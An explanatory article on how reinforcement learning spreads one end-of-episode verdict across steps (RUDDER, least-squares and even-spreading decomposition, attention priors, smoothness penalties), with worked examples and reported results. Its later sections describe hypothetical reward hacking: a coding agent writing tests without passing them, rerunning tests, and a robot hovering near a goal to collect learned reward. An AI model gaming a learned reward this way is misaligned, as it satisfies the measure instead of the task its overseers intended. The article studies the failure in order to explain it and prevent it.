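# How priors on the timing of learned rewards change what agents are incentivized to do

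## From one verdict to a reward for every step

Reinforcement learning trains an agent (a program that acts, such as a game player, a robot controller or a language model with tools) by trial and error. The agent tries something and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. In the textbook version the agent receives a reward after every step, but in practice it often receives only one, at the end, for the whole attempt. The training method then has to assign a value to each step. There are many ways to do this, and the choice can change what the agent ends up doing.

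### The basic quantities

Take an agent that writes a report in four steps. At step t the agent is in a *state* s_t, meaning everything about the situation that matters for what happens next (here, the task and the draft so far). It picks an *action* a_t, such as checking a figure or adding a chart. One complete run is an *episode*, or trajectory:

τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T), with T = 4 for the report.

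The *policy* π is the rule by which the agent chooses: π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. A *step reward* r_t = r(s_t, a_t) is the number for a single step, and the *return* adds up the step rewards of an episode:

G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T

The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts for 7.29. At γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

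The *value function* is the return that the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows π:

V^π(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

Fixing the first action as well gives Q^π(s, a), the expected return after taking a in s and following π from then on. The *advantage* is the difference between the two, that is, how much better an action is than the policy's average from that state:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

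An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return, and V* is its value function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the same definitions for tasks without a fixed end.

Suppose a judge gives a careful report 10 and a showy one 8, the opening step commits the agent to one or the other, and γ = 1. A policy that picks each opening half the time has a value of 9 at the start, so the careful opening has an advantage of +1 and the showy one −1. An optimal policy always opens carefully, so V* at the start is 10. Relative to V*, the careful opening has an advantage of 0 and the showy one −2.

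### Why the verdict covers the whole episode

People can often tell whether a job was done well without being able to score each step. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot folding a pile of clothes. Nobody knows how to write a useful reward for each motion of the arm, but anyone can look at the pile afterwards and judge whether it is folded well.

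Another reason is the effort of scoring. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* that a person might refuse to score every moment of a car's driving. They add that someone who has to rate every screen of an interface gets impatient, which affects the ratings. In other tasks there is nothing to judge until the end. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, give the example of molecule design, where a chemist can measure the target property only after all the modifications are complete.

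The verdict can take several forms. Efroni and colleagues assume a numerical score, while Chatterji and colleagues assume only success or failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) proposes graded categories, which are easy for people to give and carry more information than yes or no. A judge may instead compare two episodes and say which is better.

### What a single number at the end costs

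The simplest training rule, REINFORCE, runs an episode and then moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction

ĝ = R(τ) · Σ_t ∇_θ log π(a_t | s_t)

where R(τ) is the verdict and each term of the sum is the direction that makes the action a_t more likely. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, read two sources of noise off this formula. The sum has one random term per step, so its variance grows with the length of the episode, like a random walk. And the same final outcome, which may owe a good deal to luck, multiplies every term. If a report scores 10 despite a wrong figure in step 2, the update makes the wrong figure more likely along with everything else. Averaging over many episodes sorts this out eventually, but each one costs computing time.

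The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline. GRPO, a widely used method for language models, runs a group of attempts at the same task and subtracts the group's average verdict from each attempt's verdict. The result shows whether an attempt beat the others, but every token (a word or word fragment) in the attempt still gets the same number. Li and colleagues find that such training can run well for hundreds of updates and then collapse. Using their own baseline, which varies from token to token, they matched the results of groups of 32 attempts with groups of only 4. So better statistics can remove part of the noise without changing the reward.

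This matters more in longer tasks. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) puts a language model's solution to a school maths problem at around 500 tokens and to a hard competition problem at up to 30,000 or more. Agents that browse or write software take 10 to 100 or more turns and routinely use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 makes the run fail, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass/fail verdict, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than with one turn. This estimate is based only on length, and the real figure will also depend on how much the outcome varies and how the steps interact. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that bad cases can be worse than this, because the same action can be followed by different final returns from run to run, and the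 variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Methods that learn a value function have a different problem. *RUDDER* (2018), which introduced return decomposition, compares two ways of estimating values. Temporal-difference learning updates each state's estimate from the next state's estimate. When the reward comes only at the end, new information enters only at the last step, so the earlier estimates take a long time to become correct. Monte Carlo estimates use complete returns, which avoids this delay but gives them high variance.

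A pass/fail verdict also carries little information, at most one bit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that for episodes of more than 10,000 tokens, this is less than 0.0001 bits per token. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, supplies about 3 bits per token for most of its course. The article describes these figures as upper limits and acknowledges that a bit about success may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a hasty comment.

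*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds on that allowance. In RL, language models often improve strongly within ten updates, which would be impossible in pre-training. The essay's explanation, which it labels speculative, is that the few bits RL provides are all relevant to the task, while most of what pre-training provides is noise for that task. This seems right, provided the model already succeeds some of the time, a condition the essay also accepts. One number per episode is enough to adjust a capable model slightly, but far too little to teach a long task from nothing.

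The form of the verdict matters too, perhaps more than how late it arrives. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides an episode of H steps into m equal segments and has a judge rate each one. It measures regret, the total shortfall against an optimal policy over the course of training. With yes/no ratings, the regret bound contains the factor exp(H·r_max / 2m), where r_max is the largest possible step reward. For H·r_max = 20, that factor is about 22,000 with one segment and about 12 with four. This is because the chance of a yes follows an S-shaped curve in the segment's total reward. Long segments tend to land on the flat ends of the curve, where the answer is nearly always the same and good actions are hard to tell from bad ones. If the judge instead reports each segment's total reward as a number, the best achievable regret does not depend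 on m, so more frequent ratings hardly help. These theorems apply to small, fully enumerated environments in which step rewards add up.

### What the verdicts leave open

Dense step rewards would ease most of these troubles, so a common strategy is to construct them. Ren and colleagues write the standard assumption as

R(τ) ≈ r̂(s₁, a₁) + r̂(s₂, a₂) + … + r̂(s_T, a_T)

where r̂ is a learned step reward. This suits goals that are sums by nature, such as the distance a robot runs or the number of products a factory turns out. It suits a report less well if, say, the conclusion contradicts the introduction and each would be fine alone. Chatterji and colleagues do without the assumption, and then the best policy may have to take account of the whole history of the episode instead of its current state.

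Even where the assumption holds, it leaves the step rewards largely undetermined. The careful report supplies one equation, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ = 10, with four unknowns. Efroni and colleagues count how often each pair of state and action occurs in each episode and fit the step rewards by least squares, so each verdict becomes one linear equation with those counts as coefficients. More episodes help only if they combine steps differently. If every report in the data contains exactly one research step and one drafting step, no number of verdicts will separate "7 for research, 3 for drafting" from the reverse. Ren and colleagues call the fitting problem "ill-posed" because there are vastly more steps than verdicts, and they warn that some solutions fit the scores well but are of little use for training a policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that even exact returns for every episode the agent could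 produce leave the reward open to potential shaping, changes that cancel out over an episode.

Comparisons have the same weakness. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that a judge prefers episode 1 to episode 2

exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

with G₁ and G₂ the two returns. For returns of 10 and 8 this comes to 88%, however the points fall within each report. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the usual result of having too few comparisons: the totals come out right, the spread within the episode comes out wrong, and the reward then fails on episodes outside the data.

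The spread therefore has to come from a *temporal prior*, an assumption about how rewards are distributed over the steps of an episode. Verma and Metcalf state their prior explicitly. They train a model to predict what happens next in the environment, treat the steps it attends to most as the important ones, and push rewards to be proportional to that importance. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, this reached success rates of 80% or more with as little as half the feedback that rival methods needed, so a well-chosen prior can save a lot of human labour. Other priors are easy to overlook. Giving every step an equal share of the reward, for example, assumes that every step contributed equally. If nobody chooses a prior, the spread depends on the architecture of the reward network and the accidents of its training.

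### Three ways to pay for the same report

Suppose the careful agent spends two steps reading and checking, so the quality of its work first becomes visible in the analysis at step 3. The showy report opens with a glossy summary and charts, and any merit it has is visible at step 1. Here are three ways to spread each score across the steps.

| Report | Spread | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
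| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | All at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Careful | Evenly | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Careful | When quality becomes visible | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Showy | All at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Showy | Evenly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Showy | When quality becomes visible | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The undiscounted sums agree with the judge in every row. Reward functions whose undiscounted sums agree on every possible episode are *return-equivalent*, and a method that checks only totals cannot distinguish between them. Without discounting, the careful report wins by 2 points under all three spreads. With discounting, it still wins under the top two because both reports receive their points on the same schedule. Under the third, which places points where quality becomes visible, the showy report wins at any γ below about 0.89.

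### Three questions about any spread

Whether the optimal policy changes depends only on how the finished reward ranks policies. The optimal policy is where training would end if it ran perfectly and without a time limit.

Real training does neither, so how shaping affects the course of learning is a separate question. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) notes that agents with different potential-based shaping rewards converge to the same optimal policies but learn differently along the way. The differences can be large. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) proves that certain choices of shaping reduce the amount of experience an agent needs, and in its experiments agents learned from less experience with no loss in final performance. In the report example, rewarding the agent only at the end and spreading the reward evenly favour the same policy at γ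 = 1, but with evenly spread rewards the agent gets some feedback at the first step.

The reward may not hold for episodes unlike those that people judged. Suppose a reward model learns from the even spread that a careful step is worth 2.5, and the agent then writes the report in six careful steps. The total rises to 15, though no judge said that a longer report was better. If the whole reward came at the end, the total would still be 10.

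McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this kind of failure by freezing a learned reward and training a new agent on it from scratch. In a simulated running task, training the original agent for longer between rounds of comparison improved that agent but made the new agents worse, probably because the comparisons then covered mostly good running and a new agent starts out running badly. In a smaller environment with two rooms, the original agents rarely entered the outer room. The reward network produced spuriously high values there, and some of the new agents pursued them. Averaging five reward networks removed the problem in that environment. These experiments used synthetic judgments and simple tasks, so they show that the failure happens but provide little evidence about how often.

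Skalse and colleagues give the general reason, which is that when a new environment leads to very different states, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases, that is, on the prior. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results. It uses feedback to correct a faulty reward, then trains fresh agents on the corrected version. These agents came close to optimal behaviour in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but in the glucose task, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used.

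## Return decomposition

Return decomposition replaces the single reward at the end of an episode with step rewards that add up to it. If the sums are correct for every possible episode, the timing of the step rewards doesn't change the best policy. The methods below differ in how they divide the final reward among steps and in whether the sums stay correct when the agent does something new.

### Why equal totals leave the best policy unchanged

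The probability that a policy π produces an episode τ depends on the starting state, the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

P_π(τ) = p(s₁) · Π_t π(a_t | s_t) · p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Rewards do not appear in this formula. Now take two reward functions whose undiscounted returns G and G′ agree on every episode. For any policy π, the expected returns are

J′(π) = Σ_τ P_π(τ) G′(τ) = Σ_τ P_π(τ) G(τ) = J(π)

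Every policy has the same score under both reward functions, so the same policies are optimal. *RUDDER* states this as its first theorem, and *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) gives a similar short proof for environments where the agent sees only part of the state.

The proof requires the two returns to agree on every episode any policy could produce, including episodes no judge has seen. If they disagree on even one kind of episode, training can steer the agent towards episodes of that kind.

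The guarantee that moving reward leaves the best policy unchanged also requires γ = 1, because otherwise moving a reward in time changes its discounted value. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward to the events that explain an outcome and keeps the total fixed, but it allows the training algorithm to discount afterwards. If the algorithm does discount, equal totals no longer guarantee the same best policy.

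Finally, the step rewards must be allowed to depend on the history of the episode, because some episode scores cannot be written as a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. RUDDER therefore uses a wider class of problems, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, but the reward may also depend on earlier ones.

### RUDDER: paying for changes in the forecast

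RUDDER starts from completed episodes and their returns. It trains an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it, to predict the final return after every step. Write g_t for the prediction after t steps, with g₀ = 0. The new step reward is the change in the prediction:

r_t = g_t − g_{t−1}

These differences add up to g_T, the last prediction. RUDDER corrects any error in that prediction by adding R(τ) − g_T after the end of the episode, so the total always equals R(τ).

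The Linz institute behind RUDDER, publishing as ml-jku, explains the idea with an agent that has to take a key, open a door and reach a treasure. Suppose the treasure is worth 10 and the current policy reaches it in 10% of all episodes, 40% of episodes where the agent has the key, and 90% of episodes where it has opened the door. The numbers for a successful episode are as follows:

| Event | Predicted return | Step reward |
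| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | 1 | +1 |
| Takes the key | 4 | +3 |
| Opens the door | 9 | +5 |
| Reaches the treasure | 10 | +1 |

The steps in between don't change the prediction, so they earn nothing. If the agent takes the key but then wanders until time runs out, the prediction falls from 4 to 0. The agent then loses 4 points and ends with a total of 0.

In the ideal case, the network's predictions are correct on average. An agent holding the key has an expected final return of 4 and has already received 4. Its later rewards may be positive or negative, but they average zero. RUDDER defines a redistribution as optimal when the expected sum of future rewards is zero, whatever the agent has just done. The value of an action is then its average immediate reward, so the agent no longer has to pass information back through hundreds of steps or average over many possible futures. *RREDCoT*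 (2026) applies the same condition to the reasoning text of language models.

The condition holds only for one policy at a time. If the agent learns to open the door whenever it has the key, taking the key becomes worth more than 3 points, and the network has to learn the new value. Until it does, the rewards still add up to the right totals, so the best policy is unchanged, but learning is slower. RUDDER also acknowledges that proving that training will reach the best policy is difficult, because training can settle on a worse one.

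The choice of network matters because any fluctuation in its predictions becomes reward. A network without memory must estimate the expected return afresh from each state, and each small error gives the agent a reward or penalty unrelated to what it did. An LSTM's prediction tends to stay constant unless something new enters its memory. But if the final state records everything that mattered, the network can predict the return from that state alone and ignore the early actions that caused it. To prevent this, RUDDER gives the network the differences between successive states instead of the states themselves.

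### RUDDER's results

RUDDER's original experiments, from 2018, began with three small tasks designed to expose weaknesses in competing methods. In the first, small immediate rewards distracted the agent from defusing a bomb, which could bring a large but uncertain reward at the end. In the second, the first choice determined the expected return, but many later random events also affected it. In the third, which lasted 20 steps, the best policy received −50 at the second step and 150 at the end, while every other policy received +50 at the second step and nothing more. The experiments measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best possible expected return, over 100 trials. RUDDER was significantly faster than every other method at every delay tested, and its lead over temporal-difference methods grew exponentially with the delay.

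On 52 Atari games the picture was more mixed. The comparison was with PPO, a standard training algorithm, with and without RUDDER's step rewards. RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and PPO alone in 20. At the end of training, RUDDER had the higher score in 29 games and PPO in 23, which is not far from an even split. The large gains came in four games that *RUDDER* singled out for their delayed rewards:

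| Game | RUDDER | PPO alone | Frames between first related action and reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowling | 192 | 56 | 200 |
| Solaris | 1,827 | 616 | 122 |
| Venture | 1,350 | 820 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 4,770 | 1,616 | 272 |

Each score is an average over three training runs with ten trials each. RUDDER states as a limitation that, without delayed rewards, training the extra network takes time and may bring no benefit.

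RUDDER needs extra episodes because it learns its predictions from scratch. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) compares it with another method on a version of RUDDER's introductory example, in which an agent decides whether a watch is worth repairing and learns the result 50 steps later. Selvakumar's method runs a statistical test to find which parts of the state the agent's actions control, then records returns only for the decisions that matter. Over 20 runs, it took an average of 1,532 episodes to reach about 95% correct decisions, while RUDDER took 3,327. The test works here because the state consists of a few simple variables. Selvakumar considers such causal discovery intractable for language agents and uses a rule of thumb for them instead.

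### Fitting the sum directly

Least-squares decomposition does without forecasts. It looks for a step reward r̂(s, a) that minimises

L = average over episodes of (R(τ) − Σ_t r̂(s_t, a_t))²

Efroni and colleagues studied the same fit for small environments, using a table instead of a neural network. Unlike RUDDER's reward, r̂ depends only on the current state and action, so any standard algorithm can use it, and it can score a new step before the episode's return is known. But there is no correction at the end of the episode, so the predicted rewards add up to the true return only where the fit is accurate.

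The method is also expensive, since calculating the error for a single episode means running the network on every step of it.

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, avoid the fit altogether. They spread each verdict evenly over the steps of its episode, then average what each step has received:

r̂(s, a) = average of R(τ) over past episodes that contain (s, a)

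Dividing this by the number of steps T gives each step an equal share. When all episodes have the same length, the division does not change which policy is best. The method needs no extra network. Gangwani and colleagues describe it as the natural choice when nothing is known about which steps matter.

After averaging, however, the step rewards usually no longer add up to the verdicts. In a two-step example from Gangwani and colleagues, the agent chooses A or B, then C or D, and has tried all four combinations equally often. The table gives the verdicts and the sums of the averaged step rewards for this example and for a variant in which the method picks the wrong path.

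| Path | Verdict | Sum of step rewards | Verdict (variant) | Sum of step rewards (variant) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, C | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| A, D | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B, C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B, D | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.25 |

In the original example, the sums are wrong for three of the four paths, but A then D still has the highest sum. In the variant, A then D is again the best path, with a verdict of 3, but the step rewards favour B then D. This happens because C followed A half the time and the verdict was 0, which lowers A's step reward. Least squares also favours B then D on these data, since no step rewards for A, B, C and D can reproduce all four verdicts.

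Further training can correct this. Once the agent mostly chooses D, the episodes with A score 3 and those with B score 2, so A overtakes B. Gangwani and colleagues therefore update their averages throughout training. They warn that if the agent gets stuck in one region, misleading rewards can keep it there, though they did not see this in their experiments.

### A bridge between the two

Ren and colleagues connect least squares with even spreading. Their randomized return decomposition picks K of the T steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards, multiplies by T/K and compares the result with the verdict. The network therefore has to process only K steps. On average over the random choices, the error works out as

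L_K = L + average over episodes of T² · Var(r̂) · w, with w = (1/K) · (1 − (K−1)/(T−1))

where L is the least-squares error and Var(r̂) is the variance of the step rewards within an episode. Sampling thus adds a penalty for uneven rewards. When K = T the penalty disappears, which leaves plain least squares. When K = 1, each step has to predict the whole verdict by itself, and the best fit is even spreading. Ren and colleagues use K = 64 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps, which gives w ≈ 0.015, about a seventieth of the penalty at K = 1.

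The penalty began as a side effect of saving computation, but it also improved learning. Ren and colleagues tested a version that subtracts an estimate of the penalty, leaving the plain least-squares error. This version learned more slowly in most of the test environments and ended with worse policies. In these tests, a preference for even rewards helped more than an unbiased fit to the totals.

### Cutting the episode in two

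Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, split the verdict between stretches of behaviour instead of single steps. They cut an episode at a random point c and train a network F to satisfy

F(steps 1 to c) + F(steps c+1 to T) ≈ R(τ)

An episode of 1,000 steps can be cut in 999 places, so one verdict yields many training examples. Because F takes a whole stretch of steps in order as its input, it can reward combinations of steps that a sum over single steps would miss. The reward for step t is F(steps 1 to t) − F(steps 1 to t−1), much as in RUDDER.

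This difference depends on everything that came before, and standard algorithms handle such dependence badly. A second network therefore learns the average difference for each state and action. Lin and colleagues tested removing this network on four tasks, and performance fell on all of them.

The averaging weakens the guarantee, because the step rewards now match the verdicts only on average, and only over episodes of the policy that produced the data. Lin and colleagues show that this is nearly enough to improve that policy, because the resulting action values differ from the true ones by an amount that depends only on the state, which doesn't change how actions rank within each state. But the proof that equal totals preserve the best policy requires agreement for all policies. Neither argument would apply if someone froze these rewards and trained a very different agent on them.

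Lin and colleagues also varied the number of cuts. With no cuts, the network learns to predict totals, but nothing in its training favors a sensible division of them. With a cut after every step, the method becomes step-by-step least squares. Neither extreme performed acceptably on any of the four tasks, and one or five cuts worked best. Together with Ren and colleagues' result, this suggests that matching the totals is easy and that most of the benefit comes from a method's assumptions about how to split them.

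### Concentrating credit on important steps

Hindsight PRIOR, the method of Verma and Metcalf, makes nearly the opposite assumption to even spreading. It starts from comparisons between episodes, so there is no numerical verdict to divide. Instead it takes the return Ĝ that the reward model itself currently predicts for an episode and divides that in proportion to importance:

target for step t = α_t · Ĝ

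α_t is the attention weight on step t in Verma and Metcalf's predictive model, averaged over the model's layers. Training minimises the error on the human comparisons plus λ times the squared distance between the step rewards and these targets. The comparisons determine which episodes should score higher, and the attention weights influence how each episode's score is divided among its steps.

Both parts are necessary. When Verma and Metcalf made λ very large, the agent learned nothing, which makes sense, since a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the second part perfectly.

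With equal weights of 1/T in place of its attention weights, Hindsight PRIOR did about as well as PEBBLE, the preference-learning method it builds on, and sometimes better. With attention weights, it needed less feedback and experience than either. So in this setting, dividing the return was not enough by itself, and it mattered which steps got the credit. Concentrating credit further by sharpening the attention weights brought no additional gain. In one task, opening a window, Hindsight PRIOR with 20% wrong labels did better than PEBBLE with perfect ones.

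Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that the weak point is the assumption that steps which matter for prediction also matter to the judge. In the report example, opening a charting tool would help predict the next several steps, but a judge may not care about it. In their examples from Atari and robot-arm tasks, the two kinds of importance overlapped considerably.

### What later comparisons measured

Most of the later experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent controls a jointed body that must run, hop or swim. The researchers withhold the usual reward at each step and give the agent the total at the end of the episode. In the table, SAC is a widely used training algorithm, GASIL imitates the agent's own best episodes, and LIRPG learns an additional reward alongside the policy.

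| Source | Method | Baselines | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gangwani and colleagues | Even spreading | SAC on the delayed reward, GASIL, a network that predicts returns | Learned fastest on all tasks (5 runs each) |
| Ren and colleagues | Randomized decomposition | Even spreading, RUDDER, GASIL, LIRPG | Generally faster, with better final policies (30 runs each) |
| Lin and colleagues | Sub-trajectory differences | RUDDER, even spreading, randomized decomposition | Faster on most of seven tasks, slightly behind the last two on one (5 runs each) |
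| Verma and Metcalf | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE and three extensions of it | Success score of 0.66 against 0.53–0.56 on robot-arm tasks (5 runs each) |

In Gangwani and colleagues' tests with TD3, another standard algorithm, spreading the return evenly across steps raised the score over ordinary training from 235 to 2,981 on a hopping task and from −123 to 6,844 on a running task. The agents trained the ordinary way had learned almost nothing, so these gains mainly show that some form of step reward is necessary on these tasks. The differences between decomposition methods are smaller and vary by task.

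These benchmarks also favour the assumption under test, because the researchers create each verdict by adding up step rewards, so a correct decomposition must exist. A human verdict on a report may not have one. One exception among the benchmarks is a task in which Gangwani and colleagues had a robot arm insert a peg into a hole, with a reward that depended only on the peg's final position. Spreading that reward evenly over the steps scored 160, against 104 for SAC on the delayed reward and 90 for random actions. This is encouraging, but it is one task with one simple kind of verdict.

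Comparisons in this area also tend to rely on earlier ones. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses randomized decomposition as its only baseline, on the grounds that Ren and colleagues had already compared it with the other methods. *Latent Reward* (2024) uses more baselines, including least squares, even spreading, randomized decomposition and sub-trajectory differences.

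Strictly speaking, the proof does not cover many of these agents, because they were trained with discounting. Gangwani and colleagues used γ = 0.99, and Ren and colleagues also describe training on a discounted objective. The good scores are therefore evidence that the methods work on these tasks but do not confirm the guarantee.

### When the agent leaves the judged data

A learned r̂(s, a) assigns a number to every step, including steps in combinations that no judge has seen. Suppose a coding agent's data contain two relevant kinds of step, "write tests" and "pass tests". They always occur together, once each, and the judge gives those episodes 10. Let w and p be the rewards for the two steps. The data say only that

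w + p = 10

Many fitting procedures favor small values when more than one solution fits the data. The solution with the smallest w² + p² is w = p = 5, and even spreading gives the same answer if it divides the verdict equally between the two steps. The agent then discovers that it can write tests three times and pass none, which earns a total learned reward of 15, although the judge would give it 0.

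| Split | Write | Pass | Write once and pass | Write three times, pass none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest numbers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| All on passing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All on writing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Judge's verdict | – | – | 10 | 0 |

All three splits fit the data perfectly. Only the second also gives the right total for the new behaviour, and nothing in the data favours it. This does not contradict the proof, because the proof's first condition is not met. The totals agree on the judged episodes but not on every episode the agent can produce.

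New verdicts can correct this. If the judge scores the new episode, the data also include the equation 3w = 0, so least squares moves all the credit to passing after a single correction. Spreading the credit evenly reacts more slowly. Writing tests had a share of 5 in one episode and 0 in the other, so it now earns the average, 2.5, while passing still earns 5. The honest episode and the trick both total 7.5, and it takes another bad verdict before the honest episode earns more.

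RUDDER's correction at the end would reveal the trick immediately. If the step rewards added up to 15 and the verdict was 0, the correction would be −15. But this requires a verdict on every training episode, which is expensive when a person rather than a program does the judging. Avoiding that expense is a common reason for learning a reward.

More verdicts from the judge don't always correct the learned reward. Suppose the agent now earns nothing for writing tests, but finds that it can run a passing test suite repeatedly. The judge gives 10 whether the tests pass once or three times, so the reward for each pass, p, would have to satisfy both p = 10 and 3p = 10. With one episode of each kind, least squares gives p = 4. One pass then earns 4 and three passes earn 12, so the agent keeps rerunning the tests even though the judge has scored both kinds of episode. This happens because the learned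 reward can't distinguish the first pass from later ones. If the state records whether the tests have already passed, the fit can assign 10 to the first pass and 0 to the rest, which matches the judge's scores.

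## Smoothness priors on reward

A smoothness prior assumes that neighbouring steps of an episode have similar rewards. Some methods penalize jumps in the reward while fitting it. Others blur the recorded rewards before training a model on them. Smoothing usually makes a reward easier to learn from, but it can also reward the agent for getting close to success without achieving it.

### Three penalties

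The penalty goes back to Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*. Their robots learned from demonstrations, and the method inferred a cost c(x) for each state x, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Many cost functions explain the same demonstrations, and a neural network may settle on a jagged one. To discourage this, they added the term

Σ_t [(c(x_{t+1}) − c(x_t)) − (c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}))]²

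These are squared second differences, so they measure how much the slope changes. A cost that rises or falls in a straight line has no penalty. Finn and colleagues argue that rapid variation is often a symptom of overfitting and makes a cost harder to optimise again. They accept that a sharp change is sometimes preferable, but found slowly changing costs adequate for every behaviour they tested.

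They also tested the method without this term, on simulated reaching and peg insertion. Performance was significantly worse in all four settings, and the arm no longer got the peg into the hole.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, cite that penalty as their inspiration but use first differences. Their method, LEOPARD, fits a reward to comparisons and demonstrations together. For an episode of T steps, its penalty is

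(1/(T−1)) · Σ_t (r_{t+1} − r_t)²

averaged over all complete episodes in the data. Brown and colleagues say that this gives rewards an agent can learn from more easily, and that it worked well in practice. They don't report a test without it. LEOPARD clearly beat two rival methods on all four of its tasks, but the rivals differed in much else, so the comparison reveals little about smoothness.

SPLASH, the method of Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, penalises absolute differences of both kinds:

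λ₁ · mean |r_{t+1} − r_t| + λ₂ · mean |r_{t+2} − 2r_{t+1} + r_t|

with λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 20. Its task is capture-the-flag between teams of robot boats. The episodes are so long that the reward model sees only one timestep in every 40. The comparisons therefore do nothing to set the rewards of the skipped states, and the penalty is there to fill the gaps.

In an ablation, Crowley and colleagues plot the learned reward over one game. With the penalty, the curve is less noisy and follows gains and losses better. They did not train an agent on this reward, and the boats that played on the Charles River used a policy that imitated human players. Of the three penalties, only Finn and colleagues' has a test that shows its effect on behaviour.

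### What counts as smooth

The table gives the penalty for several ways of spreading 10 points over five steps, before any averaging or weighting.

| Step rewards | Squared first differences (LEOPARD) | Squared second differences (Finn and colleagues) | Absolute first differences (SPLASH) | Absolute second differences (SPLASH) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
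| 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 | 25 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 200 | 600 | 20 | 40 |

Under LEOPARD and SPLASH, the smoothest way to distribute any total reward is to spread it evenly across steps. A penalty on first differences is zero only when every step earns the same reward, which is R/T if the rewards over T steps must add up to R. A penalty on second differences alone is zero whenever the rewards follow a straight line, so it doesn't determine the slope.

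A heavily weighted smoothness penalty on a single episode therefore spreads the reward evenly across it, as Gangwani and colleagues do. A lighter penalty gives a compromise between the even spread and the rewards that best fit the judgments.

If the reward climbs by H in k equal steps, the squared first differences add up to H²/k, so a squared penalty is much smaller for a gradual climb than for a jump. The absolute first differences add up to H however many steps the climb takes. In SPLASH, only the penalty on second differences is smaller for a gradual climb.

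### Hovering near the goal

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal and nothing before that. A smoothness prior spreads the 10 points over five steps, so the robot earns 2 points in each of the four states leading to the goal and 2 at the goal itself. If a model then learns this reward as a function of the current state, the robot can collect the 2 points for one of the earlier states again and again.

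| Behaviour | Original reward | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight to the goal | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in one approach state for ten steps, never finish | 0 | 20 |
| Stay in the last approach state for ten steps, then finish | 10 | 28 |

Discounting doesn't solve this. At γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal is worth 8.2, and hovering forever is worth 20. The smoothness penalty doesn't help either, because a constant reward of 2 per step is perfectly smooth. The learned rewards in the previous section failed on new behaviour because the data didn't determine the split, but here they fail because the prior favours a bad one.

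*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) describes the same incentive in imitation learning, where it arises without smoothing. A classifier learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent gets more reward for steps that look like the expert's. One common version of this reward is never negative, so it encourages agents to stay near the expert's path by moving in loops or making tiny movements instead of finishing the task.

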